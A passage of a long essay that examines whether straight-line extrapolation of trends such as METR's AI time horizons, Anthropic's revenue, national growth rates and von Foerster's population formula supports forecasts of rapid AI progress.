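In *Straight lines on graphs*, a METR researcher who blogs as joelbkr starts from the belief that AI improves at a similar pace everywhere, but doubts that the speed-up since 2024 is general. One suggested reason is that test tasks and training tasks have grown more alike, because both must be easy to mark automatically, so the trend covers a shrinking part of all work. Another is that METR's hardest tasks favour AI, since in some of them the model can check its score any number of times. A third is luck, as there were only about 20 useful data points.

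Epoch AI's results fit the first of these explanations. Its best-known measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Progress on the ECI, on METR's horizons and on an index of mathematics tests had sped up, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers train them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. It warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

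METR's November 2026 update included tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. None of the designs was good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below.

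A few ratings like these aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. METR says that it has too few judgment tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz, one of its researchers, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". This leaves a gap in the evidence about the abilities, such as choosing a promising research direction, that matter most to forecasts of AI doing its own research.

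### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on the tasks in METR's original set. The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the models' time horizons on internal tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's work were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

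Naam's benchmark figures are time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores, not METR measurements, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. But an error large enough to remove a 33-fold gap seems unlikely, and the gap is in the direction we would expect from METR's own caveats.

If the gap were constant, it would affect only the level of the trend, not the growth rate. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace. The table shows how much the gap changes a forecast of when AI will have a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. The forecast starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and assumes that the same gap applies at 50% success.

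| Starting level | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 33 times lower, about 1.2 hours | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |

Naam argues that the slope is wrong too, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. This is the more damaging claim because it would push distant dates back by years, but it rests on only four months of data from one company.

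Internal records also have selection effects, because employees decide what to give a model. If they hand over harder work as models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than ability. Some requests may also be impossible. If 15% of tasks at every length can't be done by anyone, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so reaching an 80% horizon would be much harder on real requests than on tasks METR knows to be solvable. Naam discusses this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of those in the data.

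*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares models without converting scores into hours. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on the ECI, an index of easily marked tests.

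### What happens when a test fills up

Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, further progress can't raise the score much. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

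Anyone who kept plotting Tier 4 scores would see progress flatten because of the test's ceiling. Researchers avoid this error by moving to a harder test, but that introduces other errors. The tests in use at any moment are mostly ones that models still fail, which makes AI capability look too low. Growth can also look too fast just after a test launches. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 questions on any attempt, and the test's makers keep only the 700 or so that it got wrong. The model's score on those questions is zero by construction. When the same model tries them again, it will get about 30%, and a graph will show rapid progress even though the model hasn't changed.

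Models have twice become too capable for METR's tasks to measure them well. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR adopted a larger set in January 2026, and within weeks models were close to the limit of what it could measure. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

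When few tasks are hard enough to make a model fail, the estimate of its time horizon depends heavily on those tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The fix therefore lowers the slope of the trend as well as its level, but a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling.

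Changing the tasks had a larger effect. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on the new one, which raises the estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference may be partly chance, and the new set should be better because it has more long tasks. Still, forecasters who treat the doubling time as a fact about AI should allow for a difference of this size from the choice of tasks alone.

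Longer tasks are also expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The human times in METR's November update are mostly estimates. A consistent error across all tasks would shift the level of the trend but not its growth rate, but here the error mainly affects the newest and longest tasks. Suppose that experts guess twice the true time for those tasks and that horizons really doubled three times in the past year. METR would then count four doublings and calculate a doubling time of three months instead of four.

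### Models nobody releases

A developer that trains a disappointing model may never release it, and METR doesn't test every released model. On its time horizons page, METR warns readers not to treat the results as a complete record. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement.

Leaving out weak models makes the average model look better than it is, but it can't change a line fitted to record-holders, since a weak model would not have set a record. A line fitted only to record-holders can still hide a stall, as the list of airspeed records did. A year of models that failed to beat the old record would add no points, and the line would keep its old slope. One version of Epoch AI's data avoids this by recording the best model available on each day, so a stall appears as a flat stretch.

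Developers can also keep strong models private for a while, which makes the public level of capability too low. In a graph of Anthropic's models that METR published in November 2026, two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same date. In the forum comment *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) calculates that this gap equals about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year. Such gaps would distort the slope of the public trend only if they grew or shrank over time.

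### A famous graph

Researchers have published many measures of AI progress, but few became famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote that METR's measure was many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called METR's measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable systems. A measure that rose slowly or erratically would probably not have attracted so much attention.

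This kind of selection makes the slope look too steep. Suppose 20 measures all have a true doubling time of seven months, and random error typically shifts each estimated growth rate by 10%. The fastest of the 20 will appear to double about every 5.9 months, and an article about that measure alone will overstate progress even if it reports every number accurately.

We can check for selection by looking at what happened after the measure became famous. Mutual funds that companies chose for their early returns did no better than other funds once they opened to the public. If the slope of METR's trend had been due to luck, growth should have slowed after March 2025, but it sped up. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, noted that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five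 chance of more than 40. By November, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take people about 40 hours.

That result comes from new tasks with mostly estimated times, so it is an imperfect test of a forecast based on the old tasks. But Cotra wrote down the forecast in advance, and the result was well above the trend. People's choice of this trend in 2025 can't explain its speed since then, though its fame may have contributed, because developers know which tests the public watches and may train harder on similar tasks.

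### Is the curve already bending?

Before the 2026 results came in, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a slowdown as well as they supported continued exponential growth. They took the 15 record-holders up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which came out in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂).

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential.

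As Ge and colleagues acknowledge, comparing these errors is not a fair test. The sigmoid has an extra parameter, and both errors are measured on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues also fitted the sigmoid to the horizons, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the longest horizons. A 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the total, while overestimating a two-second horizon tenfold adds about 0.1. So the comparison mostly shows that the sigmoid fits the last few models more closely.

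Later models exceeded the fitted maximum. A sigmoid reaches half its maximum at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the maximum can't be much more than four and a half hours. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026. Eleven days after the paper appeared, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a lower bound of 5.3 hours.

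Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and the benefit it gets from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They proved that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points looks roughly exponential until the last one passes its inflection point. In their fit, basic ability reached its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. Without a new technique, growth should have been slowing by late 2026, but METR's November update showed horizons still doubling every 3.6 months.

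These failures don't show that a plateau is far away. A sigmoid that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential it resembles, and METR can't measure horizons nearly that precisely. A ceiling at 20 times today's best horizon would therefore be undetectable now, although models would reach it in about 16 months at the current pace. METR defends its exponential with a similar point, saying that small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when a curve has not yet bent. Both sides can agree that past horizons alone aren't enough to predict where growth will stop. Ge and colleagues said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were.

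### When a tenfold jump is a small step

Nguyen and Fithian questioned another assumption in METR's method, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. It was close to METR's straight line for most lengths, but difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes.

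A model that gets slightly better can therefore cross this range quickly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's on all 12 scores they used. Their estimates differed most from METR's for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

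Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons, so the overall slope was nearly unchanged. Ability depends on a model's performance on all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one range affects it little. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result means a forecaster should not infer much from the speed of progress over a few models in 2023 and 2024.

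Future estimates could go wrong in the same way. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not rise steadily with length beyond that. A small improvement would look like two doublings in task length if month-long tasks were barely harder for AI than week-long ones, and a large improvement could look like a stall if they were much harder.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's repeated runs are less informative than they look. If a model's runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Six runs on one task therefore give much less information than single runs on six tasks, which makes the shortage of long tasks more serious.

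### From a trend to a date

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, was one of the most influential forecasts to use METR's trend. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) updated the project's forecasts. It focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

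The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues turned this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, close to 2^0.8. They then estimated the date in several ways.

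| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
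| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste here means skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first four methods are ordinary extrapolations, with a threshold and a slope. The last is the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which more capable AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Its makers don't know the values of its inputs, so they run it many times with different values. For this update they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026.

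Discarding runs that contradict an observation is a sound way to learn from it if the observation is right. But in August, the chance of a speed-up this large was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model. Suppose that METR's method would always produce an estimate this high if the true figure was at least that high, and would do so 10% of the time if the true figure was lower. Taking the model's 4% at face value, there would be a 71% chance that the estimate was too high (0.096 / (0.096 + 0.04)). The AI Futures Project doubted its model instead, and it lists possible reasons the model was wrong. That may well be the better choice, but the forecast of early 2027 comes from the small share of runs that were already the fastest.

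Lifland and colleagues' forecast moved later when they also required runs to show a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026. The remaining runs had slower growth than those that matched only the November figure. The forecast therefore depends on how many recent observations the model has to match.

Agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them rely on information from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues note that Anthropic staff may overestimate their own productivity. The slope in METR's graph of Anthropic's models also depends on which models it includes. When dprkay allowed for a sudden jump with the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, the trend after the jump was 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues in its assessment that a jump is not the whole explanation, and dprkay agrees that the slope probably rose too.

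Readers can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they relied on the redacted material, but much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Naam's case for slower progress is also limited, because it relies on figures that OpenAI and Google chose to publish and includes little or nothing from Anthropic, the company the faster forecasts depend on.

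## Do growth records leave out the countries and firms that fell behind?

The forecasts that predict the earliest arrival of automated AI research rely heavily on data from Anthropic, whose sales have recently grown faster than its main rival's. Economists made a similar choice in the 1980s, when they used the records of countries that had become rich to study whether poor countries catch up with rich ones.

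### Sixteen countries that succeeded

Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, used figures for 16 industrialised countries from the economic historian Angus Maddison. In 1870 Australia, the leader, produced about eight times as much per hour of work as Japan, which came last. By 1979 the United States led and Japan was still last, but the gap between first and last had shrunk to a factor of about two. Baumol fitted a line to the 16 countries:

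yearly growth in per cent, 1870–1979 = 5.25 − 0.75 × ln(output per hour in 1870).

According to this line, a country half as productive as another in 1870 grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster, which shrank the gap to about 13% over 109 years. The line accounted for 88% of the variation in growth, so a country's starting point seemed to matter far more than its policies. Baumol suggested that industrial countries copy one another's innovations, and that those furthest behind have the most to copy.

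Maddison had set out to study capitalist economies that succeeded, so his 16 countries excluded any that were well off in 1870 and then fell behind. Choosing countries this way can make poorer countries appear to catch up when they did not. Suppose 20 countries start with an income of $500 a person and 20 with $1,000. Each country's income then grows either sixfold or twelvefold, with even odds, whatever its starting point. A century later, a historian studies the countries with at least $6,000 a person. All the countries that started richer qualify, but only those that started poorer and grew twelvefold do. In this sample, income grew twelvefold in the countries that started poorer and about ninefold on average in those that started richer, so the poorer countries seem to have been catching up.

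The economist Paul Romer raised this objection before Baumol's article appeared. Baumol answered in a footnote, using data on 72 countries from 1950 to 1980. The countries that were richest in 1950 also converged, though less strongly than Maddison's 16. The 72 countries as a whole did not converge, and some of the poorest grew most slowly.

### Countries that looked promising in 1870

De Long (1988), in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, rebuilt the sample as someone in 1870 might have chosen it. A country qualified if its income per person in 1870 was at least that of Finland, the second-poorest of Maddison's 16. This rule excluded Japan, which was poorer than Finland, and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain.

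De Long checked this choice against where investors had put their money. By 1913 the British and French had invested £54 a head in Argentina and £26 in Chile, but only about £1 in Japan. In 1870 the average Argentine was slightly richer than the average Italian or West German. By 1979 the average Italian was 1.4 times as rich as the average Argentine, and the average West German more than twice as rich.

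De Long measured catching up by relating each country's income growth from 1870 to 1979 to its income in 1870, both in logarithms. A slope of −1 means that the 1870 gaps had disappeared by 1979, and a slope of 0 means that they were unchanged on average. The slope was about −1 for Maddison's 16 countries and −0.57 for the new group of 22, so about 43% of a typical gap remained in the larger group. New gaps had also opened. The standard deviation of log income, which measures how far apart countries are, fell by about two-thirds among the 16 but rose slightly among the 22, from 0.32 to 0.33.

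Even −0.57 probably overstates how much poorer countries caught up, because historians' estimates of income in 1870 contain errors. Suppose two countries both had $800 a person in 1870 and $6,000 in 1979, but historians put the first at $600 in 1870 and the second at $1,000. The first will seem to have grown tenfold and the second sixfold, so the first will seem to have caught up with the second, although the two were equal at both dates.

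De Long's correction for this depends on how large the errors are. In the central case, the errors vary as much as the growth that the line doesn't explain. The table shows the slopes with and without the correction, and how much they depend on individual countries.

| Countries | Slope if the 1870 figures are exact | Slope after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison's 16 | −1.00 | about −0.95 |
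| De Long's 22 | −0.57 | 0.11 |
| The 22 without Chile | −0.72 | −0.23 |
| The 22 without Australia | −0.43 | 0.77 |
| The 22 plus Japan | −0.72 | −0.31 |

The corrected figure for Maddison's 16 comes from applying De Long's method to his data. It hardly differs from the uncorrected one, because incomes in 1979 had almost no relation to the 1870 estimates in that group. Errors in the data therefore don't explain Baumol's result on their own. With the fairer sample, both the errors and the choice of countries matter. Starting in 1913, when the records are better, gives a corrected slope of 0.02, which again means no catching up.

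The other rows show that 22 countries are too few to settle the matter. Adding Japan restores some catching up, while dropping Australia, whose 1870 income historians may have overstated by as much as a third, makes the gaps widen. A rule based on what people knew in 1870 has to leave out surprising successes like Japan as well as include disappointments, even though leaving out Japan may look like a way to get the desired answer.

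De Long reports that Baumol accepted the basic criticism. In reply, Baumol and Wolff's *Productivity growth, convergence, and welfare* (1988) showed that a small enough group of the richest early countries did converge. But choosing the group's size because it gives convergence reintroduces hindsight. A fair test sets the entry rule and the cutoff using only information available at the start, then keeps every country that qualifies. Anarkulova and colleagues did this for stock markets, keeping those that later closed or collapsed.

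### Fast growth rarely lasts

A fair sample also helps show whether fast-growing countries keep growing fast. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Country characteristics that economists often use to explain growth, such as education, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades, so they are too stable to explain why a country's growth changes so much from decade to decade. Luck explained part of the change, especially shifts in the prices of a country's exports and imports.

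Even over 30-year periods, a country's past growth was a poor guide to its later growth. Among 23 countries with records back to 1870, the correlation between growth in one 30-year period and the next was 0.12. The belief that some countries are natural fast growers rests largely on a few famous cases. Without Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, the already low correlation between growth in 1960–73 and growth in 1974–88 falls by half.

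In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) compared growth across decades for 142 countries. The correlation between growth in the 1990s and the 2000s was 0.24, and between the 1970s and the 2000s it was about zero. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It happens because many of the fastest growers in any decade were temporarily lucky.

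Pritchett and Summers also listed 28 episodes since 1950 in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 were followed by slower growth, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1%, about the world average. The method could not detect episodes shorter than eight years, which makes fast growth seem to last longer than it does. Seven episodes were still under way, which has the opposite effect.

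They then applied these patterns to China, whose income per person had grown by 9.7% a year in the 2000s. Extending that rate would have raised China's total output from $9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033, whereas the usual regression to the mean implied about $20 trillion. One version of their calculation predicted growth of 5.0% a year for 2013–2023. China's official figures show growth of 5% to 6% a year, much closer to the forecast based on other countries' records than to the extrapolation.

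Extrapolation can work well when growth is already near the average. Pritchett and Summers projected Denmark's income per person forward from 1916 at its 1890–1916 growth rate of 1.9% a year, and their forecast for 2010 was only about 1% too low. They point out that regression to the mean would have given much the same answer. They also acknowledge that it is partly circular to say that leading countries grow steadily, since countries that stopped growing are no longer leaders. Argentina, for example, was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890.

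Their evidence applies only loosely to AI trends. Countries' growth rates vary around a world average of about 2%, but training compute and time horizons have no comparable average. Booms also persisted more than slumps. On average between 1980 and 2011, about 44% of a country's above-average growth carried over into the next period, compared with 7% of below-average growth. Even 44% is far below the 100% that a straight-line forecast assumes.

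### Bursts of growth before 1800

Economies also grew quickly for a while long before modern industry. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls these bursts efflorescences, and examples include the Dutch Republic in its golden age and China under the early Qing emperors. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, argues that Western economies stood out after 1800 because they combined engines powered by fossil fuels, experimental science, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood both mechanics and experiment, not because of growth itself. Goldstone thinks this combination developed only in Britain.

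If that is right, a Dutch forecaster in 1650 could have had decades of good growth figures and still been wrong about the next century, because the figures alone would not have shown whether the cause of the growth would last.

The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis concluded from yearly figures beginning in the thirteenth century that long-run performance improved mainly because economies shrank less often and less sharply, and that faster growth in good years contributed less. For example, an economy that grows by 3% in 60 years of a century and shrinks by 3% in the other 40 averages about 0.6% a year. If it shrinks in only 10 years of the century, the average rises to 2.4%, even though it still grows by 3% in good years. Extrapolating from only the good years assumes that the economy will not shrink again.

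### Sales persist better than profits

Companies face more competition than countries do, and they can disappear. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, studied American listed companies from 1951 to 1998. Only about 10% of them grew by more than 18% a year over ten years, even with reinvested dividends included.

Chan and colleagues then counted how many companies beat the median growth rate every year for several years running. If each year were a coin toss, 3.1% would do so for five years. For sales, 6.3% did, while for earnings 3.0% did, about what chance would produce. Over ten years, chance would produce 0.1%, and the actual figures were 0.9% for sales and 0.2% for earnings. A company can keep its sales growing by cutting prices or opening new branches, but competitors tend to reduce its profits.

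These percentages leave out companies that went bankrupt or merged before the ten years ended, as well as those that started with a loss. The sample had about 2,900 companies in a typical year, but the ten-year earnings growth rates rest on about 1,000. Part of that gap arises because the sample grew over time and its later, larger years had no ten-year record yet. Still, a company picked at random at the start probably had a smaller chance of ten years of fast growth than the published figures imply.

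Investors pay more for companies they expect to grow. But Chen (2017), in *Do Cash Flows of Growth Stocks Really Grow Faster?*, found that the cash flows of these expensive companies did not later grow much faster than those of cheap ones.

### Extending Anthropic's revenue

Schubert argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (May 2026) that revenue growth is probably the most direct evidence that AI will become a large part of the economy within ten years. Schubert thought that people who expect very long AI timelines have the burden of proof, because their view requires that growth to slow dramatically. For national economies, Pritchett and Summers instead put the burden on people who expect unusually fast growth to last, and think forecasters should assume it will slow.

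In the online discussion that followed, a critic made the calculation described earlier. Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold since 2023, to $30 billion a year in spring 2026, and six more years at that pace would take it to $2.7 quadrillion. Revenue would reach $9 trillion in three years and pass world output in a little over four.

The critic also claimed that extending any growing company's growth gives absurd results, using the example of Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain whose revenue rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. The critic said another 30 years of this growth would make the chain larger than the American economy. That overstates the result by a factor of about 100. The chain's revenue would be roughly $370 billion after 30 years, and it would take about 60 years to pass the American economy. Extrapolation eventually fails for both companies, but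 it could work for decades for Jersey Mike's and only for a few years for the other company.

In November 2026 Fortune reported figures from a securities filing by Anthropic. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The table starts from the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion and shows what revenue would be if each pace continued.

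| Growth per quarter | Growth per year | Revenue passes today's world output |
|---|---|---|
| 144% (second quarter of 2026) | 35-fold | Late 2028 |
| 61% (average, 2023 to spring 2026) | 6.7-fold | Mid-2030 |
| 47% (third quarter of 2026) | 4.7-fold | Mid-2031 |

Sceptics can fairly say that the fastest growth did not last, and that anyone who had extrapolated from it would already be far off. They can also say that even the slower growth rate, if extended, leads to an impossible result within five years. Growth must therefore slow much further unless the world economy starts growing at an unprecedented rate. Using the curve as evidence for AGI is circular if the curve depends on revenue that only AGI could produce.

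Schubert's side can reply that growth slowed from an exceptional quarter to near the earlier trend. Extending the 2023–2026 curve from $30 billion in the spring gives an annual rate of about $61 billion by the middle of the third quarter, and the actual rate was $68 billion. In May the critic had offered to bet that the rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026. At 47% growth a quarter it would reach about $120 billion, so six months after the argument the bet was still close. The critic had also cited a leaked company projection of about $150 billion for 2029, and Anthropic was already taking in nearly half that three years early. These figures support taking the trend seriously over a few quarters, but not extending it for six years.

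For longer forecasts, other companies' records are a better guide than a straight-line extrapolation. One commenter on Schubert's essay quoted a rule that fast-growing software companies' growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Applied to Anthropic from the third quarter, the rule gives revenue of roughly $400 billion to $650 billion a year by late 2029, and $1 trillion to $3.5 trillion by 2036. The 2036 range is 1% to 3% of today's world output, which is enormous for one company but far short of an economy run by AI. The rule may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic and OpenAI both kept more than doubling their revenue each year at a size where the commenter's source had found no precedent. It could also be too optimistic for an ordinary company, because it comes from companies that an investor had already identified as growing fast.

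Choosing Anthropic is a form of selection. According to the same commenter, its revenue grew by about 800% in 2025, while OpenAI's grew by 200% to 300%. Some of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, and that growth will end once the rivals have few customers left to lose. A forecaster estimating world spending on AI should add up the revenue of every AI company that was selling in 2023, including those that have since failed, and of the companies that entered later.

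## Can the history of world output be extended to explosive growth?

Some forecasters think AI could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now. Gross world product (GWP) grows by about 3% a year, and these forecasters call growth above 30% explosive. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, cites estimates in which the growth rate has already risen tenfold twice, with GWP first growing by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3% around 1400 and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took over 6,000 years and the second about 500, so someone who extends the pattern will expect the next within decades.

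Growth that speeds up in this way is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the level of output and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The date predicted by one famous forecast of this kind has already passed.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a single formula to them:

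N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. For 1990, 36.87 years are left. Applying the exponent gives 35.6, and dividing 179 billion by that gives 5.0 billion people. The estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7%.

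| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 270% |

Von Foerster's predicted doomsday date of 13 November 2026 had a margin of error of five and a half years. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

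The formula did well for more than thirty years after its publication. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of it in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. But according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, whereas the formula required it to keep rising, to 2.7% by 1990. Population stayed ahead into the 1990s because it was already 8% above the formula in 1960 and then grew faster than the formula for some years.

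Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have kept concluding that the forecast was on track. In 1987 Umpleby, who followed the forecast for decades, published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", although the growth rate had by then been falling for 24 years. A forecaster watching for the end of an accelerating trend should therefore plot its growth rate as well as its level.

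The trend broke because people chose to have fewer children. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is roughly half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had called for. Their paper ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold families to just over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that von Foerster and colleagues never believed in the date and expected some such limit to take effect. This is a fair reading of their intentions, but the formula was still flawed because it had no term for people's choices.

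*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the population curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola fits well only from about 1700 to 2000, and it reaches infinity in 2030. A much slower curve fits better before 1700, and extending it would have put infinite population in the year 3130. By contrast, von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that Elizabeth I could have predicted "doomsday", the date of infinite population, to within 110 years, but they assumed she already had the right formula.

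After 2000 the data depart from the hyperbola, and Yakovenko replaced its rise to infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, using a curve shape borrowed from physics. That peak already looks too low. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.30 billion for July 2026, based on UN projections. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but they stood at 8.06 billion in 2023 and at current growth would also have passed 8.23 billion by mid-2026. The UN (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Even a forecaster who knew the hyperbola had ended, and had 23 years of data on what followed, could not infer the new limit from the curve.

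### Why growth might feed on itself

Von Foerster and colleagues justified their formula by contrasting people with fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for a fixed supply of food, so their numbers level off. People can talk and copy what works, so a larger population may cope better with its environment and grow faster.

Later economists put ideas at the centre of this account. Everyone can use the same improved plough design, unlike a meal, which feeds only one person. If each person has some small chance of a useful discovery, a population of 200 million will make twice as many discoveries a year as a population of 100 million. Before about 1800, people mostly used extra output to raise more children. More people therefore produced more ideas, which raised output, which in turn increased the population.

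In symbols, if y is the size of the population or the economy, the growth rate is s·yᴮ, where s is a constant and B is the strength of the feedback. When B is 0, growth is exponential at the steady rate s. When B is above 0, the rate rises with size:

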